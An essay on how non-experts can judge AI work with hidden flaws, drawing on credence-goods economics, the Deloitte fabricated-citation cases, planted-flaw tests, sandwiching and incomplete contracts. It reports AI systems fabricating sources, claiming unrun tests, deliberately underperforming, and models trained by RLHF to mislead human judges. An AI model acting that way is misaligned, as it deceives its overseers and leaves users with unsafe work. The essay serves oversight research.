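# How a non-expert can oversee AI work whose faults only a specialist would see

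## The problem of buying work one cannot judge

A non-expert who oversees expert work has to decide whether to accept, pay for and rely on something whose worst faults only a specialist would recognise. Patients, litigants and car owners have always been in that position, and economists have studied it since the early 1970s. AI agents, which are software systems that plan and carry out whole tasks with little human involvement, have made it much more common. People now give these systems work they could not have done themselves, such as writing programs, drafting contracts and answering medical questions. In economics, the principal is the party that wants the work and must decide whether to accept it, and the agent is the party that does it. With AI work, the agent is the system itself, and the supplier is the company that trains or sells it. The problem comes from hidden quality, which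 is the part of quality that the principal cannot judge without specialist knowledge, even after delivery.

### A government report with invented sources

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties in the country's welfare scheme. Three days before the final report was due, an official emailed Deloitte a list of faults in the draft, including dead links in the footnotes and a page without a number. In the email, which the department later released, the official did not ask whether the sources existed, though the department may have made other checks.

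Deloitte's 237-page report for the Australian government appeared in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book she had never written. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew "instantaneously" that something was wrong, because he had never heard of the book. He found up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. He thought an invented quotation from a federal judge was more serious than the false references, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's compliance with the law.

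Deloitte explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI tools for two finishing jobs, shortening the summary of a court case and completing the citations, and that its own review had caught only some of the resulting errors. So Deloitte, too, was a principal that had accepted faulty work. It first told the client that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list, but five weeks later it had also corrected the case summary in the body of the report. It maintained throughout that the findings and recommendations stood. The department demanded the final instalment back, and CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, a little over a fifth of the price. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and took responsibility for a failure of "review and oversight processes". The web page for the Department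 of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026.

The case is only partly an example of hidden quality. Rudge needed his knowledge of the field to notice the first false reference at a glance, but once he had raised the alarm, checking the rest was clerical work. A table in the released papers goes through the references one by one and marks several of them "Unable to find". A catalogue search could not show whether the recommendations were sound. The department had only Deloitte's word for that, and when Deloitte asked it to approve a press statement that stood by the findings, an official declined because the statement rested on "Deloitte's assurance processes and assertions".

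### When the buyer learns the quality

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying (a chair), from experience goods, which show their quality in use (a restaurant meal). Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973. Even after buying a credence good, the buyer cannot tell whether it was the one needed or, sometimes, whether the provider delivered it at all. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives car repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city as examples, and brings the separate models of such markets into one framework.

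A single piece of AI work can fall into all of these classes. The buyer of a program can see before paying whether it has the screens she asked for, learns within a few weeks whether it crashes, and may never learn whether a competent attacker could get in. A security hole has no visible effect until someone exploits it, so she is worse off than the car owner in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, who can at least see after the repair whether the car still breaks down.

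Older markets provide rough measures of how much buyers are harmed when they cannot judge the work they buy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Some of the gap may reflect differences in health and habits rather than unnecessary surgery. Still, we would expect a difference in this direction if surgeons recommended fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can judge their advice.

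A provider of credence goods can wrong the buyer in three ways, and each has a counterpart in AI work:

- Undertreatment: the customer needs a thorough job and gets a simple one. A coding agent undertreats if it makes a login form cope with ordinary typing errors but not with hostile input.
- Overtreatment: the customer needs a simple job and gets an elaborate one whose extra benefit does not cover its extra cost. An agent may rewrite a whole program where a one-line correction would do. If the supplier bills by the amount of text that the system processes, the supplier earns more from the rewrite.
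- Overcharging: the customer pays for something that the provider never delivered. An agent reports tests that it never ran, or lists sources that it never consulted. Rudge's complaint that the Deloitte report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but unread, belongs here.

Whether a buyer should worry most about undertreatment, overtreatment or overcharging depends on what the buyer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain this through the incentives of a dishonest garage. Suppose the customer cannot watch the repair but pays only if the car runs afterwards. The garage then earns nothing from undertreatment. It also gains nothing from overtreatment, because an expensive repair costs it more than a cheap one billed at the same price. So it overcharges, doing a cheap repair where that is enough and billing for an expensive one. If the customer can also ask for the replaced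 parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do, but it is tempted to replace parts that had nothing wrong with them.

A trustworthy log of the commands that a coding agent ran does for its principal roughly what the old parts do for the car owner. It exposes phantom work and leaves open whether the work was the right work. But the garage story assumes that the customer notices a failed repair. Where the flaw is hidden that assumption goes, and undertreatment, which saves the provider the most effort, comes back in. (Under certain conditions on customers, switching costs and liability, honest provision is nevertheless the better business.)

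### What the parties can see, prove and write down

Seeing a fault does not by itself give the principal a remedy. Quality is observable if the principal can see it. It is verifiable if the principal can prove it to a third party who enforces the agreement, such as a court. It is contractible if the parties can describe it beforehand in terms the third party could apply.

The invented book was easy to verify because a publisher's list settles the matter, but another dispute in the same correspondence was harder to resolve. Deloitte had cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney to support a recommendation about system design, and Rudge's side objected that the article argues against that kind of system. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and the objection misguided. A specialist in welfare law may quickly see who is right, but a judge would have to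 hear two specialists and choose between them. The department based its claim for repayment on a contractual requirement that the report meet "professional quality standards", which is much easier to enforce against made-up sources than against a weak argument.

An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves some actions or circumstances unspecified. Nearly all real agreements are incomplete, and instructions to AI agents tend to be more so than most. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, what it must report, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass parts of the job to other agents.

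The training objective has similar gaps. During training, the supplier scores the system's outputs by some rule and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rule can reward only what the supplier managed to describe or measure. If it rewards code that passes the tests and reads well, resistance to attack is left unspecified and care over it goes unrewarded. A builder paid by the finished room is in much the same position with the wiring behind the plaster. Economists have a formal model of the cost-cutting that such gaps encourage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, discusses the parallel between incomplete contracts and training objectives. Kolt counts it among the most important contributions on AI systems as agents.

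How far the economics applies to AI is open to dispute. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, an essay written with Tom Davidson, lists several obstacles in order of seriousness. The most serious is that economic models almost never make the principal less able than the agent. An extensive search, which included asking contract theorists, found two papers that do. Less serious obstacles are the assumptions that somebody can enforce the contract and that the agent works for pay. The essay treats the missing wage as a minor matter because computing power or some other resource could replace it in the models. The first obstacle is harder to dismiss here, because the problem is that the principal knows less than the agent. The models can still explain the supplier's incentives, since the supplier earns fees and can be sued.

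### Too long, too hard, or hostile

"Nobody can check all this" may describe any of three difficulties, and they call for different remedies.

A buyer may miss faults simply because there is too much to read. In October 2026 Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte over a second AI-aided report, this one about universities (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* (UA.News), citing The Guardian's findings, says the report put the costs of one merger option at $514 million up to the first day and $145 million over the following five years, but gave the total as $399 million instead of $659 million. Anyone with a calculator could have caught the error, but apparently nobody did before the state had paid. Extra hours, a second reader or a short program would have been enough to find it.

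Spending more time on a piece of work does not help a reader who lacks the competence to judge it. Someone who cannot program may read a piece of code ten times and still not know whether it leaks patient records. The principal then has to get help from an expert, or ask for the work in a form that can be judged without expertise.

The agent may also work against the reader by deliberately placing faults where the reader is unlikely to look. Even a competent reader with plenty of time can miss these faults, and any check becomes less useful once the agent can predict it. Nothing in either Deloitte case suggests that this happened.

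In practice, the problems of too little expertise and too little time overlap. Rudge saw in a moment what a clerk could have found only by looking up entries in a report with more than 140 footnotes. Expertise can therefore save time, and extra time can partly make up for a lack of expertise. Kolt warns that monitoring might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Overseers of such agents would face both problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

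### Where hidden shortfalls come from

The simplest source of these faults is that the system cannot do the job, and the principal cannot tell. Another is training that rewards appearance. If the people or programs that score outputs cannot detect a certain kind of fault, training does not discourage it, and may favour outputs that merely look careful. The third is that the system deliberately does worse than it could, because of some aim it has acquired or because someone built it to.

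Deloitte's letter about its citations fits either of the first two explanations. Staff gave the tool a full source list and a set of draft citations and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide. It returned entries in the right style, but some were for works that do not exist, which can be explained without any intention to deceive.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A more capable model helps with lack of ability, but it might make the other shortfalls harder to find, since it can also produce more convincing surface quality and better guess which parts a reader will examine. Skimping, from here on, means any saving of effort or cost by the agent or its supplier that lowers hidden quality, whether intended or learned in training. This excludes an agent's plain inability but includes a supplier's quiet substitution of a cheaper, weaker model, even if that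 model performs as well as it can. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave differences in experts' ability out of their model, so its results concern providers who could have done the right thing and chose not to.

### An invented example: 400 modules for a clinic

In a hypothetical case, a clinic manager who cannot program orders 400 software modules (small, self-contained parts of a larger program) from a coding agent. All of them pass every test she can run, but some have a security flaw that those tests do not check for.

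| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Modules ordered | 400 |
| Modules with a security flaw | 10%, or 40 |
| Flaws that the manager's own reading catches | 20%, or 8 of 40 |
| Sound modules that she wrongly rejects | 5%, or 18 of 360 |
| Flaws that a specialist catches | 80% |
| Specialist's fee | $200 per module |
| Cost of each flaw left in | $5,000 |

If she accepts everything, the 40 flaws cost the clinic $200,000. If she reads all 400 modules herself, she catches 8 flaws and leaves 32, which cost $160,000. She also sends back 18 flawless modules, so more than two thirds of her 26 rejections are mistakes. The $160,000 excludes her hours and the needless rework, so it somewhat understates the cost of her review. A specialist who examines every module charges $80,000, finds 32 flaws and leaves 8, which cost another $40,000. The total of $120,000 is the lowest of the three, but two thirds of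 it is the specialist's fee.

The manager, however, knows hardly any of these numbers. She has 400 passed tests and code that looks fine to her. She would first have to take measurements to learn that a tenth of the modules are flawed and that her own reading finds only one flaw in five.

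## Measuring what a non-expert overseer misses

Before the clinic manager relies on her own reading, she can measure how accurate it is. She needs to know her miss rate, which is the share of flawed modules she lets through (80% in the example), and the share of sound modules she rejects (5%). The miss rate alone can mislead her, because a reviewer can lower it by rejecting more work.

### What an acceptance is worth

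The manager rejects 26 of the 400 modules and accepts 374, of which 32 (8.6%) are flawed. If she had accepted all 400 unread, 10% would have been flawed. A module she has read and approved is therefore only slightly less likely to be flawed than one she hasn't read.

The same calculation works for any reviewer. Let b be the share of the work that is flawed before the review, m the reviewer's miss rate, and r the share of sound work that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then:

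flawed share of accepted work = (b × m) / (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − r))

For the manager this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855), or 8.6%. Her acceptance is weak evidence that a module is sound because she accepts flawed modules almost as often as sound ones (80% and 95%). If she sent back a random fifth of the modules, she would still catch about a fifth of the flaws, but the modules she kept would, on average, have the same share of flaws as the whole order.

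She finds one flaw in every 50 modules she reads, and each flaw would have cost $5,000, so reading a module prevents $100 of damage on average. If her time and the needless rework cost more than $100 per module, the clinic would do better to accept the order unread.

### Planting known flaws

To find out her miss rate, the manager can add to her order some modules whose flaws somebody else knows about:

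1. Someone who can program takes 40 modules that the same agent wrote for a comparable job and puts one security flaw into each, recording where it is.
2. The programmer runs the manager's usual tests on each altered module and replaces any that fail. The natural flaws in her order all pass those tests, so the planted ones should too.
3. The programmer mixes the 40 modules into the 400, with nothing in the file names, dates or layout to give them away.
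4. The manager reviews all 440 in her usual way and at her usual pace. For each rejection she notes what she thinks is wrong.
5. The programmer counts a planted flaw as caught only if her note points to it. She rejects 26 modules in 400 anyway, so she would send back two or three of the altered ones even if she had noticed nothing.
6. The programmer takes the altered modules out again before anyone installs the software.

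If a specialist charges as much for planting a flaw as for examining a module, the test costs $8,000, a tenth of what the specialist would charge to examine the whole order.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might evaluate AI work that is too difficult for them, Leike (2023) described a version for chatbot answers and credited a colleague with the idea. A person or an AI system takes an answer that a chatbot gave to a real user and makes it worse in a known way. Each evaluator then sees either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and has to find the flaw. Seeing both would make the flaw too easy to find. The original answer may have other faults, but only the planted one affects the evaluator's score, so nobody has to establish a perfect answer first. The same design can compare evaluators who work alone with evaluators who have help.

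Suppose the manager catches 8 of the 40 planted flaws. The best estimate of her catch rate is 20%, but luck strongly affects the result of a test this small. The 95% interval, which is the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with her result, is roughly 9 to 36%. She would need about four times as many planted flaws to halve the width of the interval. The table shows what each end of the interval would mean for her order, assuming every reader wrongly rejects 5% of sound modules.

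| Catch rate | Flaws left in the order | Flawed share of accepted modules | Damage avoided per module read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (low end for the manager) | 36 | 9.6% | $45 |
| 20% (best estimate) | 32 | 8.6% | $100 |
| 36% (high end for the manager) | 26 | 7.0% | $180 |
| 80% (a specialist) | 8 | 2.3% | $400 |

Even at the high end, 7 in 100 accepted modules are flawed. So a small test is enough to show the manager that she shouldn't rely on her own reading, though it leaves her very unsure how bad that reading is. The test would give much weaker support for a favourable conclusion, because even if she had caught all 40, her true miss rate could still be almost 9%.

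### Why planted flaws tend to be easier to find

The catch rate for planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two are equally hard to find. Planted flaws are probably easier to find, for several reasons.

People plant the flaws they can think of, and these are likely to be the ones other people would think to look for. When Leike showed results from an experiment on summaries, a listener asked whether the planted flaws were less subtle than the flaws in the AI system's own summaries. Leike answered that the comparison was confounded, because people introduce flaws that aren't difficult to find.

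Another listener pointed out that an evaluator might notice traces of the alteration itself, whether or not it made the text worse. In code, the trace might be a variable name in a different style or a missing check in a file where every other check is present. Leike added that if an AI system plants the flaws and the evaluator also has an AI assistant, the assistant may recognise the kind of text an AI produces when asked to plant flaws. The evaluator would then score well by detecting alterations, a skill that is useless on ordinary work.

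Natural flaws have already survived some checking. The agent's training discouraged faults that its graders could see, and the manager's tests removed some of the rest. Planted flaws have been through less checking, even if they pass her tests. A manager who knows that 40 flaws have been planted will also probably read more carefully than she usually does.

Leike suggested that people who write the flaws could show them to test readers and discard the ones the readers find, but discarding every flaw that anyone finds may leave only flaws that are harder to spot than natural ones. A reasonable compromise is to copy the kinds of flaw that specialists have already found in the same agent's work. Without some comparison with real flaws, the manager should treat her 20% as optimistic.

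### Sandwiching

The second procedure uses natural flaws and brings in a specialist only at the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI system's ability at the task lies between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who grade the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get reliably good medical advice from a language model, with no help from clinicians or medical literature, and clinicians would then judge the outcome.

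Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model, or their way of using it, until they are convinced that it performs well. The experts then check whether they were right. The outer loop repeats this with improved methods, in the hope of finding one that works at the first attempt and no longer needs the experts. For the clinic, one round would go like this:

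1. The manager picks 100 modules at random and reviews them by the method that she intends to use on the rest, with any tools she likes and no help from a specialist.
2. She records whether she accepts each module and how confident she is. After that she can't change her decisions.
3. A specialist examines the same 100 modules without seeing what she decided.
4. They compare the two lists. Her miss rate is the share of the modules the specialist found flawed that she had accepted.
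5. If the result is poor, she changes her method and tries again on fresh modules.

This test uses flaws that the agent really produces, but it yields few of them. Of a hundred modules, about ten are flawed, and the specialist recognises eight of those. If the manager had rejected two of the eight, the 95% interval for her catch rate would run from 3 to 65%. The round would have cost $20,000 in fees. The 40 planted flaws gave a much narrower interval for less money, but her catch rate on planted flaws may differ from her rate on real ones. An organisation that can afford both could use planted flaws for a first estimate and a round of sandwiching to check whether that estimate is badly off. Leike's reservation about sandwiching was that it works only for tasks with experts one can trust.

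Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with exam questions from many specialised subjects (a test called MMLU) and with questions about a story that took far longer to read than the five minutes allowed. Participants could question an AI assistant that was often wrong. They did better with it than without, and better than the assistant alone:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
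|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Best result from the AI model alone | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The confidence figures are more worrying for an overseer. With the assistant, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the experimenters pooled the four participants' answers, the pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Pooling causes part of this overconfidence, because it multiplies people's stated probabilities as if their mistakes were independent. But individual participants also judged their own accuracy on the exam questions less well when they had the assistant. On the story questions they judged it better with the assistant than without, perhaps because they could ask for a quotation and look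 it up in the text.

The experiment was small and easier than real oversight in some important ways. Each task had five participants, and the experimenters excluded the best one from each group because those two knew too much to count as non-experts. The questions were multiple choice, existing answer keys replaced the specialists, and participants saw the correct answer after each question. The clinic manager gets no such feedback. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use, because participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

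### Lay readers and medical advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a study that appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, comes closer to the position of someone who simply has to read advice and decide whether to believe it. The study used the language model GPT-3 to answer 150 questions that patients had sent to an online health service. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". On these ratings, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

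In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with an answer from either a doctor or the model, without knowing which. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors' advice.

The formula from the clinic shows that lay readers' approval is weak evidence of accuracy. If 44% of all the answers are of low accuracy, and lay readers approve 87% of those and 95% of the others, then 42% of the approved answers are of low accuracy, only two percentage points less than among all the answers.

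In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or the model had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about equally confident when right and when wrong, so their confidence did not help show which guesses were correct.

The 87% miss rate may not hold for patients in general. An answer could count as low accuracy because most of the physicians said "maybe", so some of the answers that readers accepted may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The readers were imagining themselves as patients, and they judged single answers of around 40 words without being able to ask follow-up questions. GPT-3 is also several generations old. Shekar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with newer models, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A better model should make fewer errors, but that doesn't mean lay readers would notice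 a larger share of those that remain.

### How far to trust the specialist's grade

Both the medical study and sandwiching use specialists' judgements as the standard, but specialists make mistakes too. The clinic's specialist catches only 80% of flaws. Suppose that 100 modules contain ten flaws, and that the specialist catches eight of them and the manager catches two of those eight. The manager's measured catch rate is then 2 out of 8, or 25%, although the true rate is 20%. Sandwiching overstates the manager's catch rate if both of them miss the hard flaws.

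The specialist's opinion of AI can also affect the grade. Shekar and colleagues had physicians compare the AI answers with the doctors' answers. Physicians who knew which were which rated the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy and completeness, while a different group who did not know rated the two kinds about equally. Three of the four physicians who gave the original accuracy ratings were in the group that knew, so some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been better than their label, and the lay readers may have been a little less gullible than the results suggest. A specialist who grades work for a sandwiching test should therefore not know who or what produced it, if possible.

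Two specialists may also disagree. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, measured this for AI-written news reporting. Their employer, Forum AI, develops evaluations based on expert judgement and so has an interest in the results. The researchers interviewed senior practitioners, turned their criteria into written standards, and had other experts apply the standards separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between two experts was 0.83 and 0.69 on measures of source quality and 0.72 on neutrality. That is good agreement, but the experts had detailed written standards. Two security specialists told only to "check this code" might well agree less. When the experts disagreed, a senior expert decided the case, and a larger panel voted on deeper disputes. In a smaller test, it would help to have a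 second specialist grade some of the same items, so that the manager can tell her own misses from cases on which specialists differ.

The best grader is often the person who would have to use the work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took this approach to code in 2025 and 2026 by comparing automated test results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared program. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had original authors judge research done by AI agents. These graders can object to things that a test suite or an answer key leaves out.

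### Miss rates that change with the model

A miss rate the manager measures this year may be wrong next year, even if she reads exactly as before, because the supplier may have replaced the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using scores from human raters or from a program that imitates them.

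In the question-answering task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once against a scorer built for that task and once against a scorer built from general user preferences.

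| Task | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific scorer | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general scorer | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers and programs were correct, but the judges approved them more often. With the task-specific scorer, the judges did worse than chance after training.

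The programming result is directly relevant to the clinic manager, who also relies on tests. Wen and colleagues found that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. To approximate that checking, they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all of the judge's tests. Wrong programs also had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Their logic had become more tangled and harder to read, which led the judges to rely more on tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

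These judges were not laypeople. The programmers' main handicap was the ten-minute limit, so the experiment is better evidence about hurried readers than about readers who lack expertise. A manager who can't read code would presumably do worse. The tasks were also short puzzles and reading questions, and the models were far weaker than those now in use.

A more serious objection is that the training cut the passages drastically short. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this in the code and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). In some 86 to 88% of cases, the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The scorer did not see the passage at all. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly this way, so it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

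Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general scorer, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72%, and the model's score no longer went up without a rise in accuracy. But they had changed several things at once. The missing text can't fully explain the original pattern, because when they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the score still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. They did not rerun the programming experiment, where the training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

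The original researchers defended the set-up as realistic in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies cut long texts during training and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The second point has some merit, because a rater who never opens the source can reward an answer only for how it sounds. But it doesn't explain why the text should be withheld from the model, and the original paper presented its training as standard practice without mentioning the cuts.

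The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but not the measurements of the judges, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. Equally competent judges with the same time limit accepted 18 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong outputs after the model changed. An organisation that has measured its reviewers' miss rate should therefore measure it again when the supplier changes the model, by planting flaws in the new model's work.

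### How much of the work is flawed to begin with

The manager's 8.6% also assumes that 10% of the modules are flawed before she reads them. That may be far too low for code that agents write in security-sensitive settings. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on real-world programming tasks and found that more than 70% of the code that worked correctly had security holes an attacker could exploit. ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI system write software while a person reads little or none of the code.) Telling the agents to take care over security did not solve the problem. The paper calls its benchmark challenging, so the figure shouldn't be applied to routine modules. The benchmark also didn't measure human reviewers.

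If 70% of the clinic's modules were flawed, the manager's reading would avoid $700 of damage per module instead of $100, because there would be many more flaws for her to find. But she would catch only 56 of the 280 flaws, and 224 of the 338 modules she accepted, or 66%, would be unsafe.

She can use her planted flaws to get a rough idea of which situation she is in. Suppose a specialist charges $5,200 to check only the 26 modules she rejected from her own order, and confirms that 8 are flawed. If she catches 20% of planted flaws, and natural flaws are equally hard to find, those 8 catches suggest about 40 natural flaws in the order. If her catch rate could be between 9 and 36%, the estimate ranges from 22 to 89, and chance variation in the number of catches widens that range further. The estimate is also too low if the planted flaws were easier to find. For example, if she caught 40% of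 the planted flaws but only 20% of the natural ones, she would estimate 20 natural flaws when there were 40.

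## Deciding what to specify and what to leave open

The clinic manager has learned that she catches only about one flaw in five by reading the work, so she may try to prevent flaws by writing a fuller order that lists everything the agent must do and avoid. This does prevent some flaws, but no order can cover everything, so she also has to choose who decides what it leaves open. Rewarding the parts of the work she can measure may also make the rest worse.

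### Why no order covers everything

A complete contingent contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the rewards in AI training have gaps for largely the same reasons. The last column of the table applies each reason to the clinic.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps | At the clinic |
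|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects | Nobody mentions that test files must not contain real patients' names |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money | The manager stops writing after ten pages |
| Nobody can describe the matter clearly, or prove it to a court | No known method can train for it | "Safe against a competent attacker" |
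| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward | The booking screens stay open until the receptionists have tried them |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | Designers leave the gap to a third party | A specialist will decide what counts as adequate encryption |
| One party keeps quiet about a gap that favours it | Designers withhold information from the system, or the system acts to keep its present reward | The supplier doesn't mention that it may switch to a cheaper model |

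Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the parallel for strategic silence looser than the others, since nobody bargains with a machine over its reward.

Some gaps in a specification are oversights. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. A designer who has seen this can add a reward for finishing. Other gaps are sensible, because the manager would waste her time specifying booking screens that nobody has tried. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conclude that designers should plan for the gaps.

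Agreements between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker who is paid a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A general rule against disturbing anything wouldn't fix this, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need.

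A current language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would probably avoid the vase. But it may know a convention and still not follow it reliably in work that nobody inspects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reports that security problems remained when coding agents were told to take care over security. So the manager can't count on much improvement from adding "the code must be secure" to her order.

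Training can also change behaviour that its designers never thought about. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write security holes into code that users requested. Afterwards the model suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before the training. Hadfield and Koh conclude that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising.

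### Who decides what the contract leaves out

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel lecture, describes a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Their long-term contract can't list every possible impurity, and ten years later ash turns out to matter. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. The mine's owner decides which coal to dig, because ownership carries the residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. An independent mine can therefore demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant owns the mine, it can order the cleaner coal, but the mine's manager then needs permission to try her own ideas and has to share the gains, so she has less reason to come up with them.

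*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this trade-off to work out when a government should hire a contractor to run a service, such as a prison, and when it should use its own employees. The person who runs the service can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e) without breaking the contract. (This b is not the share of flawed work in the earlier formula.) He can also put effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i), net of the cost of making the improvements. Each unit of either kind of effort costs him 1.

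The contractor controls the service, so he can cut costs without asking, and he keeps the whole saving. To get paid for an improvement in quality, he has to negotiate with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. The employee needs approval for both kinds of change. He and the government bargain over the net gain, which is the saving minus the loss of quality. His share is at most half and depends on λ, the fraction of the gain that the government could not obtain without him, which is 1 if he is irreplaceable.

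These assumptions lead to the following conditions. A prime marks the effect of a little more effort, so c′(e) is the extra saving from one more small unit of effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ × β′(i) = 1 |
| Employee | ½λ × (c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | ½λ × β′(i) = 1 |

The contractor cuts costs too much because the government bears the whole loss of quality. His condition for cutting costs therefore leaves out the marginal loss, b′(e). The employee takes the loss into account but receives only part of the net gain, so he looks for too few savings, even harmless ones. Both put too little effort into improving quality, and the employee puts in less than the contractor unless he is irreplaceable.

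To see the size of these effects, suppose that c(e) = 2√e and b(e) = e, that nobody can improve quality, and that the employee is irreplaceable. One more unit of effort then saves 1/√e and lowers quality by 1.

| | Effort e | Cost saved | Quality lost | Cost of the effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Contractor | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
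| Employee | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The contractor cuts costs by three times as much as the employee does, but the lost quality and his effort offset the entire saving. If the employee were easier to replace, with λ at ½, he would put in only 0.04 units of effort, and the net gain would fall to 0.32.

The contractor does better when cutting costs does less harm. If each unit of cost-cutting effort lowered quality by 0.2 instead of 1, the net gain would be 0.80 under the contractor and 0.66 under the employee. With these functions, the contractor is the better choice as long as each unit lowers quality by less than about 0.41.

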